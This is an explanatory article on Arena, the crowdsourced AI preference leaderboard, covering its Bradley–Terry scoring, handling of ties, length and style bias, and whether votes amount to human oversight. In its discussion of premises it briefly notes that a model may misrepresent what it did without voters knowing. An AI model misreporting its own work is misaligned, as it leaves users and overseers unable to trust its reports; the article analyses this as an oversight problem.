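# Crowdsourced preference leaderboards and human oversight of AI

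## How a crowdsourced preference leaderboard works

A crowdsourced preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes from visitors to a website. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer without knowing which model wrote which. A statistical procedure then turns many votes into one score per model. The largest such platform is Arena. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and LMSYS, an open research group, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later called LMArena, became a company in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. Its best-known ranking covers text answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Arena has separate rankings for programming, images, video and other work, and its *Product Changelog* lists one addition from October 2026, the Arena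 Alignment Index, that does not use preference votes.

LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported 4,700 votes from the first week and ranked nine models. The founders' paper on the method, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), counted about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people by January 2024. By June 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes.

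*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the platform, described it as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI, with great influence on the press, the industry and academic research. Some people go further and treat the votes as part of human oversight, which means people's ability to understand what an AI system does, judge whether it is acceptable, and stop or change it. Whether that is reasonable depends first on what a voter records and how much of that information remains after the rankings are calculated.

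### From prompt to vote

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The visitor writes the prompt. Chiang and colleagues deliberately left the prompt box empty because they wanted questions from real use, and because a fixed list of test questions can leak into a model's training data. The site picks two models, sends both the same prompt and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. A visitor who cannot decide may continue the conversation with both models, but conversations averaged only 1.3 turns in the data up to January 2024. Answers averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

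The voter ends the battle by pressing one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, one is "tie" and one is "both are bad". The voter gives no reasons and does not have to check anything in either answer. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because comparing two answers is easier for people than giving each a mark out of ten. They saw no easy way to hold so many strangers to one marking scheme, whereas anybody can look at two answers and choose. The result is a preference vote, which records that the person who asked the question thought one answer was better than the other.

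After each vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws a new pair. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but those votes are used only for research. The founders also added keyword filters that remove conversations in which a model reveals its name or maker, a moderation tool that flags unsafe requests (about 3% of the total at the time), and a statistical test to look for visitors whose votes differ too much from the usual pattern for the same pairs.

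LMArena explained in 2025 that it shows new models and top-ranked models more often than others, so that new ones collect votes quickly and visitors see the models they came for. Some models are unreleased and appear under code names as part of private testing, in which a company runs variants on the platform before choosing which to release.

### From votes to scores

A plain count of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every model gets a single number, the Arena score, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends on the gap between the two numbers:

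P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A)/400))

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of winning is one half. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The 10 and the 400 are conventions from Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same curve for Elo. Chiang and colleagues use the constant e in place of 10, which changes only the units.

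The scores are calculated by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the votes cast most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 battles out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 100, while A and C never meet. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so the fit puts A 70 points above B and B 70 above C. A is then about 140 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of battles between them. With dozens of models and inconsistent votes, no set of scores matches every pair exactly, so the procedure returns the set that fits the votes best overall.

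Arena first used Elo, which updates both players' ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but it made AI models' ratings unstable and dependent on the order in which votes arrived. In December 2023, LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* announced a switch to Bradley–Terry, which assumes each model is fixed and fits all the votes at once. The team therefore had to rate different versions of a product separately. It had previously pooled all votes for GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a larger drop than the team had expected.

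The weekly Arena report *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the text ranking for early September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480. For these two models, the exponent is (1480 − 1507)/400, or −0.0675. Ten to that power is 0.856, and 1/1.856 is 0.539, so the leader would be expected to win about 54% of decided battles between them. Against the second-place model, which had 1505 points, its expected win rate was 50.3%. Scores were much more spread out on the first board, in May 2023. The top of its nine models led the bottom one by 311 points, which gives an expected win rate of 86%.

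### From scores to ranks

Under its 2024 policy, LMSYS did not list a new model until its rating had stabilized. Each listed score has a margin of error, which narrows as votes accumulate. Arena uses these margins to calculate a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst position a model could plausibly hold. The best position is one plus the number of other models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest. Arena also shows a raw rank, which orders the models by score, with no ties.

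In the September ranking, the leader scored 1507 with a margin of 5 points either way, so its score could plausibly have been as low as 1502. Five other models in the top ten had margins that reached above 1502, so the leader could have been sixth or lower. The 22nd model had a margin of 6 points, and its range reached only 1486, well below the leader's. The votes therefore show with some confidence that people prefer the leader to the 22nd model, but only slightly, since the leader loses 46 battles for every 54 it wins against that model. More votes would narrow the margins but would not make the preference stronger.

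First place is also fragile because the gaps between the top models are very small. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes, three in every 100,000, can change which model comes first.

### Why no score is a pass mark

Only differences between Arena scores are meaningful. If the same constant c is added to every score, the gap in the formula becomes (score B + c) − (score A + c), the c's cancel, and the predicted votes don't change. Subtracting 1,500 from every score on the September board would give the leader 7 points and the 22nd model −20, but the leader would still win about 54% of battles between the two. Whoever runs the fit therefore has to choose the zero point. Chiang and colleagues set one model's coefficient to zero, and code that Arena once published added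 1,000 to every score, presumably because numbers of that size are familiar from chess ratings.

For the same reason, scores from different boards cannot be compared. In the week when Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking for front-end web development with 1797, but the 290-point gap between them is meaningless. Comparisons over time also need care, because the 1169 points of the leader in May 2023 can be related to a score from 2026 only through a chain of common opponents and a common zero.

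The ranking shows which model people prefer, not whether any model is good enough. If every model on the board became less accurate overnight but voters' choices between any two stayed the same, no score would change. A score of 1507 would not help a hospital decide whether a model is fit to answer patients, because even a board of uniformly dangerous models would have one in first place. In their 2024 conference slides, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate metric, and the founders did not set out to measure fitness in the sense a hospital would need.

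### Ties and "both are bad"

One of the four buttons, "both are bad", records an absolute judgment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' standards on the platform, treats this vote as meaning that neither answer met the voter's own threshold. Such votes make up 17.0% of all votes in the study, nearly as many as "tie" at 18.7%. Of the votes a battle can record, this one is about the closest to an overseer's judgment of whether an answer is good enough.

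The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for "both are bad" votes or ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out that the model's formula gives a tie a probability of zero. Arena's December 2023 update handled this by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. The function Arena published to do this, which the blogger bryanyzhu reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), treats "both are bad" as a tie. It adds two to the winner's tally for a decisive vote, and one to each model's tally for a "tie" or "both are bad" vote. A tie between two excellent answers therefore has the same effect on the scores as a vote that both answers are useless.

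Arena has since rewritten its code, but LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the new package, does not explain how the company now handles the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. Arena's released data record the two votes separately, and outsiders choose how to score them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of such votes, scores a tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. A plain Bradley–Terry fit cannot give both models a 0, because it counts a loss for one model as a win for the other. Anyone using it has to count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model or discard it, and either way the fit loses the information that the voter rejected both answers.

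Even an ordinary tie seems to reflect the prompt more than the models. Giving each model half credit for a tie pulls their scores together, on the assumption that a tie is a sign of equal strength. Other statistical models of ties make a similar assumption, treating a tie as more likely when the scores are closer. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on three sets of battles from the platform, in which roughly 30 to 40% were ties. For 3,000 of the text battles, they had a language model rate how difficult and how subjective the prompt was. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. When they left ties out of the rating updates, the Bradley–Terry ratings predicted later battles slightly better, by about 1%.

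If the fit counted ties as half-wins, the 54% in the September example is a share of points, with half a point for each tie. If a third of the battles between the two models ended without a winner, 54% of the points would mean winning about 56% of the decided battles.

### What the model takes for granted

Singh and colleagues list the conditions under which Bradley–Terry scores are reliable. The votes must come from unbiased sampling, the models must fall into a single order of strength, and the comparisons must link all the models, directly or through other models.

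Sampling is the hardest of these conditions to meet on an open website. A study reported by the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating systems on Arena votes and a second dataset, and found Bradley–Terry accurate only when the models had even numbers of comparisons. Arena's numbers are uneven by design because it shows new and popular models more often. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote by the probability that its pair would be drawn, so that votes on rarely drawn pairs count for more. The newer package has a similar correction for models with few battles. Reweighting doesn't correct for who votes, and the founders expected voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Reweighting also doesn't help when a company tests several private variants and publishes only the best result, which Singh and colleagues regard as a breach of the same condition.

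Ranking models by a single score assumes that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and by the margin the scores imply. If they preferred C to A, no three scores could reproduce their votes. A milder failure does occur, in which the scores predict the wrong margins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, found that votes between two versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict, and votes between two models from one company 1.12 times. Its proposed explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters decide on those details alone. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The order is therefore more reliable than the odds implied by the scores, but a company needs those odds to know how much better its new version is. Arena can also add terms for length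 and formatting when it fits the scores, an adjustment called style control.

The zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary, so battles must link all the models, directly or through other models. If two groups of models only ever met opponents from their own group, adding 200 points to every model in one group would not change any prediction about the battles that had taken place. The votes would then give no basis for ranking one group against the other. When a leaderboard constantly adds new models and retires old ones, the links between generations have to be maintained, and Singh and colleagues argue that Arena's removals have weakened them.

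All of these conditions concern only the votes themselves, so they could hold on a platform where voters regularly preferred the wrong answer. The scores would then accurately measure that preference.

### Votes as training data

Developers also use preference votes to train models. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Tang and colleagues trace the comparison of language-model answers back to InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that directly preceded ChatGPT. Like Arena, the usual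 reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but to score answers rather than models, so its scores are relative in the same way.

Arena shares some of its votes with the companies it ranks. Under its 2024 policy, a company that tested an unreleased model received the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes. According to its current FAQ, Arena also shares conversations with model providers after removing information that could identify the user. In 2025, Arena told its voters that their preferences had already changed how models are trained. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data markedly improved its performance on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. Voters' tastes can therefore shape the models that later voters compare.

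## What human oversight requires, and why votes are taken for it

People who vote on Arena influence what AI companies build, which is one reason others compare the voting to oversight. Lawyers and researchers who write about human oversight use the term more narrowly, to mean that particular people have the job of watching an AI system, understand it well enough to notice when something is wrong, and can do something about it.

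### What EU law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a useful starting point because it lists what overseers must be able to do. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and AI components of medical devices. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge of it must be able to:

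- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

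An overseer therefore needs knowledge of the system and power over it. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 explicitly requires verification only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police, migration and border authorities may be exempt.

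None of these duties binds anyone yet. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier. That law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

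Article 14 describes an overseer's job, and a voter's situation is very different, though the article places no duty on a leaderboard or its voters. The models are anonymous, so voters cannot use what they know about a particular model's weaknesses, and the pair changes with each battle, so they cannot watch one system over time. A voter can disregard a bad answer, as any user can, and can press "both are bad", but the vote does not correct the answer or stop the model from giving it to the next person.

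### When oversight is effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts, and an overseer is effective if and only if all four are present:

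- Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants it may be enough that a person can overrule its recommendation. Someone who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does someone whose stop button doesn't work.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
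- Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. People who watch a fleet of self-driving cars lose it if the work is so dull that their attention drifts.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might have all the necessary power and knowledge and use them to make the outcome worse.

Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues accept that different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, adopts the same four conditions and suggests that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions when they find their work motivating.

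A voter on Arena has self-control, since nothing prevents them from deciding freely. Epistemic access varies. A programmer who runs both pieces of code learns a lot, while someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness may not know which answer is right. As for intentions, Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in Arena, says the site appeals to consumers because it gives them free access to the newest models, often before their general release. People who come for that reason may still vote carefully, but they did not come to protect anyone from risk. Causal power is the weakest of the four, because a single vote barely moves a score and does not change any system.

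A defender of voting could reply that the crowd is the overseer, just as a legislature can hold a government to account even though one member's vote rarely decides anything. Sterz and colleagues leave room for this reply by saying that their account of individual responsibility could be adapted to groups. But members of a legislature debate the same bill and pass binding decisions, while Arena's voters judge different prompts, mostly without knowing of one another's votes, and the outcome is an average. Whether that average has any power depends on how companies respond to it.

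Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add a requirement that seems to exclude voters. They define oversight as a deliberate activity and argue that an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. However, they also describe several layers of oversight, and votes might be useful in one of them. In their hospital example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-generated report on a particular patient. A system designer provides systemic oversight by watching for declining performance over many cases and eventually retraining the system. A compliance officer provides compliance oversight by using patient reports to insist on retraining.

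Systemic oversight relies on aggregate data, which Arena's scores provide. For example, the 49-point drop between the two versions of GPT-4 means voters would be expected to prefer the older one in about 57% of battles. Someone responsible for GPT-4 could reasonably have treated the drop as a reason to investigate. But they couldn't have determined the cause from the score alone, because a change in tone could have produced the same drop as a loss of accuracy.

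Researchers disagree about whether this kind of tracking is oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervention. Sterz and colleagues consider monitoring a system's performance a separate task from oversight, even when the same person does both. Under both definitions, a score alone is not enough for oversight, because somebody still has to act on it.

### Judging work that is hard to check

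An overseer with time, training and good information may still be unable to tell whether an output is right. AI safety researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily check. Suppose a model writes 5,000 lines of code for a payment system. A customer can see whether the page loads, and an experienced engineer might find most of the faults in a few days, but a carefully hidden flaw could escape them both. Long proofs raise the same difficulty, as do summaries of documents the user has not read.

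The problem affects training too. If the raters in RLHF cannot distinguish a correct answer from a merely convincing one, training will reward both. Most proposed remedies aim to help people correctly judge work that would otherwise be beyond them, for example by dividing a task into parts that a person can check, using a second model to look for errors, or having two models argue opposite sides.

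Arena scales differently, by collecting more judgments from people who mostly work without such help. According to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than a single voter if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right about the same question, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong.

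On Arena, however, no majority normally forms about an answer, because only the person who wrote the prompt votes on it. Collecting more votes reduces the random error in a model's score, but it doesn't correct a mistaken vote about a particular answer or a mistake that most voters share.

### Evaluation, feedback, approval and auditing

People often use "oversight" loosely for several related activities. The differences are easier to see in a single setting, such as a hospital that uses AI software to look for bleeding in head scans. Gaube and colleagues also use this example.

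- Evaluation measures how well a system performs. The hospital runs the software on 1,000 old scans with known diagnoses and counts the bleeds it misses.
- User feedback is a reaction from someone who uses the system. An emergency doctor reports that the software's highlighting covers part of the image.
- Approval is a favourable reaction to an output, whether or not the output is right. A doctor likes a clear, well-organised report that has missed a bleed.
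- Auditing is a systematic check of records or procedures against a standard. A reviewer goes through six months of cases to see whether radiologists examined the scans that the hospital's rules told them to examine.
- Oversight includes the power to act. A radiologist notices the missed bleed, corrects the report and tells the clinical lead, who suspends the software for similar cases.

The hospital needs most of these activities, and they overlap. In Gaube and colleagues' version, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses as part of oversight. But an evaluation can show that the software misses one bleed in ten without anyone deciding whether that is acceptable. A preference vote is user feedback that expresses approval of one answer over another, and a leaderboard built from such votes is an evaluation. Oversight also requires someone to set a standard and have the authority to enforce it.

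### Who has linked leaderboards to oversight

The public statements that come closest to treating Arena as oversight mostly use other words, such as reliability, trust and accountability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made one of the boldest when it invested in the platform in May 2025. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) called Arena "the reliability layer for AI" and imagined "Arena-tested" becoming AI's equivalent of the Good Housekeeping seal. Midha's reasons were that fixed tests leak into training data and that businesses will not rely on systems that only their makers have evaluated. Midha looked forward to AI that hospitals could trust with diagnoses and courts with analysis.

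The Good Housekeeping seal comes from an American magazine with its own laboratory for testing household products. A toaster can fail a safety test even if it is the most popular one on the market. Arena's scores have no pass mark, so an "Arena-tested" seal would need a standard from somewhere else. Midha presented the Arena seal as a hope and wrote about reliability, not oversight. The post also listed staying neutral under commercial pressure among the company's substantial challenges.

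LMArena used similar language when it announced the investment, promising neutral and transparent evaluation. One investor, Andy Konwinski of Laude Ventures, went a little further and described the platform as the kind of work that will shape how the field "holds itself accountable". Accountability is closer to oversight than reliability is, although Konwinski did not say that voters would hold anyone to account. Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) called real-time testing "foundational for mission-critical AI" in the description of *Beyond Leaderboards*, a podcast with the founders, and listed the limits of user preferences among the topics for discussion.

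By January 2026 the company was putting more weight on responsibility. In a press release about its next funding round, LMArena (2026) said the industry shared the conviction that AI cannot scale responsibly without continuous third-party evaluation. Such evaluation could be necessary and still be far from enough.

The most direct link to oversight came from the news outlet The Next Web, whose article *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) argued that Arena's "human-anchored signal" matters to regulators because oversight frameworks need evidence from real usage. On this argument, Arena provides evidence that regulators could use, but they still do the overseeing. The article acknowledged that the platform "doesn't promise safety" and does not replace regulation or responsibility. It also distinguished preference from factual correctness and compared Arena's role to that of referees, auditors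 and rating agencies. The comparison with referees overstates Arena's role, because a referee has the power to enforce rules.

Arena's own claim seems to have grown by October 2026, when it raised another $200 million, but two Chinese reports on the funding word it differently. In IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena calls for a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect, and says it is beginning to take on this role. In 杨's *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (2026), Arena calls for a neutral third party to measure how models perform for real users, with no mention of safety. Both versions are translations, so their exact phrasing may not be reliable.

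Even the stronger version is a claim about Arena the company, which by then did more than count votes. The announcement accompanied the launch of the Alignment Index. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena said it had moved on from human preference to measuring factual accuracy and the ability to carry out tasks. Arena presumably agrees, then, that preference alone leaves something out.

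Most of these speakers had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz and Felicis invested in both 2026 rounds, and Arena's valuation rose from $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion between them. Arena sells evaluations, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its annualised revenue from them at $100 million. The claims may still be true, but the people making them stand to gain a great deal from a reputation for reliability, so the claims need support from other evidence.

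### The argument in four premises

It is easy to see why the comparison with oversight appeals to people. The judgments on Arena come from human beings, most of whom do not work for the companies being judged. The results are public, and companies care about them. To turn these attractions into an argument that voting is oversight, a defender would need four premises:

1. Voters judge real outputs in real use.
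2. Their votes track correctness and honesty.
3. The total withstands the companies being rated.
4. The result constrains which models companies train or release.

If all four held, the public would be examining AI systems, reaching sound judgments about them and making companies comply. None of the statements from investors, journalists or Arena contains the whole argument, so attributing it to them would be unfair.

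The premise about real use is the easiest to accept because visitors bring their own questions, but their use of Arena usually ends when they vote. Someone who asks for a clause in a rental contract votes within minutes, before a landlord disputes it. Many errors become visible only when someone acts on an answer, and the person harmed may not be the one who voted.

The premise about correctness is more demanding than it looks, because voters can be good at spotting errors and still rank the less accurate model first. Take two models, A and B. Let a be the share of battles in which only A is right, and b the share in which only B is right. In those battles, voters choose the right answer with probability q. In the remaining battles both models are right or both are wrong, and voters choose A with probability s. Leaving ties aside, A's share of the votes is:

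a × q + b × (1 − q) + (1 − a − b) × s

As a hypothetical example, suppose A alone is right in 10% of battles, B alone is right in 5%, and voters pick the right answer 70% of the time when there is only one. If they split evenly in the other battles, A gets 51% of the votes. If B writes a little more attractively, so that A gets only 47% of the votes in those other battles, A's total falls to about 48% and B leads. More generally, when the models are equally right or wrong in most battles, voters' slight preference about style can outweigh their real ability to recognise errors. Honesty is also hard to judge by vote, since a voter may have no way of knowing that a model has misrepresented what it did.

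The premise that a ranking can resist companies' influence matters because overseers often deal with people who would prefer a favourable result. The margins of error on Arena's board cover only random variation in the votes, so they don't show whether a company raised its score without improving its model. This premise is also in tension with the premise that a ranking can constrain companies. The more a ranking affects sales and release decisions, the more a company gains by influencing it, so a ranking that succeeded as a constraint would be harder to protect.

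The available statements support the claim that Arena influences AI companies, but not the stronger premise that it constrains them. Felicis says that AI companies treat Arena's signals as essential infrastructure, and in LMArena's 2025 announcement Bucky Moore of the investor Lightspeed called them an indispensable ingredient in how the leading companies improve their products. Sales figures also influence car makers, but they don't serve as safety regulation. A constraint would have to stop a company from doing something it wanted to do. Midha's imagined seal could become one if hospitals or governments refused to buy models without it. But if votes did not track correctness, a binding seal would be worse than none, because it would force companies to pursue the wrong goal.

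### Three possible conclusions

A reader could reach at least three positions on what preference votes are good for, depending on how much of the argument holds up.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What the votes could do |
|---|---|---|
| Votes are oversight | All four premises, and someone answerable for the result | Correct or stop a system |
| Votes are evidence for overseers | Voters judge real outputs, and the scores carry some information about quality despite companies' efforts | Help an authorised person decide what to examine |
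| Votes are only market research | Voters report their real preferences, and companies do not distort the total too much | Show which model people like |

The claim that votes are oversight faces a problem even if all four premises are true, because no voter has accepted responsibility for anything. When a radiologist overlooks an error, the hospital can ask why and change the procedure, but a voter who prefers the wrong answer has neglected no duty, and there is no procedure to repair. A defender might object that this standard is too strict because official overseers also fail. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which people missed an AI system's errors or introduced new ones, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. These failures are a reason not to reject voters merely for making mistakes, but they don't give voters the responsibility that official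 overseers have.

Votes are useful as market research. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason to care which one people enjoy using, and Arena has more data on this than most companies could collect. A buyer who wants to know about accuracy would need another source. The Next Web's article is mostly about the value of votes as market research.

The claim that votes are evidence for overseers is harder to settle, because evidence comes in degrees. A food inspector can use diners' complaints to choose which kitchen to visit, even though diners cannot see the kitchen. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new version of a model has become seriously less accurate. Its Arena score would drop noticeably in 60% of cases where it had, and in 20% of cases where it had not, because people disliked the new style. If the score drops, the chance of a serious problem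 rises from 10% to 25%, which would justify further testing, though probably not withdrawing the model. If the score holds steady, the chance falls only to about 5%, so an overseer who was worried before should still run the tests.

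## What votes reward besides correctness: length, format, confidence and agreement

If a model's Arena score falls, an overseer needs to know how likely it is that a change in style caused the drop. Length and formatting are the easiest influences to study because a program can measure them in both answers of a battle. Tone, confidence and agreement with the user may also win votes, but they are much harder to measure.

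### Estimating the effect of style

Winning answers could be longer than losing ones even if no voter cared about length, simply because better models write more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the post that introduced style control, deals with this by estimating the strength of the models and the effect of style at the same time. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength A − strength B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

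Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length in tokens, headings, bold text or lists), and each γ is a coefficient for how much that feature affects votes. The fit can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answer is the longer one, regardless of the opponent, the length coefficient goes up.

The difference in length is calculated relative to the combined length, as (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by about 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the differences so that the coefficients can be compared. In the usual form of normalisation, a z of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, which is fairly typical for the platform.

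The coefficient for length was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two equally strong models use the same formatting but one gives an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. A lead of 43 points on Arena's scale would have the same effect, and only 27 points separated first place from 22nd in September 2026. But a model would gain the full 43 points only if its answers were that much longer than its opponents' on average.

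When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so the lists coefficient then included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something the regression leaves out, such as thoroughness.

### Length on four platforms

Other platforms have run the same kind of regression. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature. It reports the site's length coefficient alongside three others, including those from Vision Arena, which covers questions about images, and Search Arena, where the models can search the web. The last column below converts each coefficient into the longer answer's chance of winning, for equally strong models and a length difference of one standard deviation.

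| Platform | Length coefficient | Longer answer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.14 | 53.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| Vision Arena | 0.27 | 56.7% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58.2% |

Longer answers have an advantage on all four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and therefore more reliable votes. That is plausible, since its first voters were 102 published researchers who each had an hour of training. But SciArena also told the models to write plain text and had another model clean up the formatting. If this made the answers more similar in length, one standard deviation would be fewer words on SciArena than elsewhere, and its coefficient would be smaller even if its voters liked long answers just as much. The regressions may also include different features. Chatbot Arena's coefficient rises to 0.267 when length is the only feature.

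Voters also seem to value longer answers more for some questions than for others. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a length coefficient of 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 for simple factual lookups. Answers to lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis. We would expect this pattern if voters partly value longer answers for the information they contain, because a question about a date or a name leaves little to add. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows correlation, not causation. Answers with more citations also tended to get more votes in their data, even when the cited pages were irrelevant.

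Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival platform on which answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative, and 20% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. These figures aren't adjusted for which model wrote the longer answer, and 2,000 tokens is more than seven times the length of an average answer in Arena's early data.

### What style control did to the ranking

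In August 2024, people were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high on Arena and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. Style was much of the reason. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also wrote that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but the model stays 6th in its table of overall ranks. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, remained first.

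Controlling for formatting changed some models' ranks substantially, even though the formatting coefficients were small. Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 8th, while controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th. A coefficient measures the effect of style in one typical battle, but a model's rank also depends on how consistently its style differs from its rivals' and how many rivals have nearly the same score.

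Style control now appears to be the default on most of Arena's boards, though the evidence is indirect. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects in search, and made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default on the search board while it studied them. It would have had little reason to announce this if ordinary Bradley–Terry were already the default elsewhere. If the text ranking of September 2026 uses style control, the leader's expected 54% against the 22nd model applies to battles in which the two answers have the same length and formatting. Its actual share of the votes could be higher or lower.

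Whether the scores are better with or without style control depends on what the reader wants to know. For market research, the uncontrolled scores may be more useful, because customers will also see the headings and long answers. LMArena has said that the leaderboard is designed to show which models people prefer, and it presents style control as research into what makes up that preference. On this view, a liking for bold headings is a bias only when somebody reads the score as evidence of accuracy, as an overseer would want to.

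### When length carries substance

One objection to style control is that it can remove real quality. The regression removes the whole effect of length, whether voters like length itself or the extra content that comes with it. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 comes from voters liking length itself and 0.10 from their liking the extra steps and examples in longer answers. Style control then subtracts 0.10 that the longer answers deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length alone.

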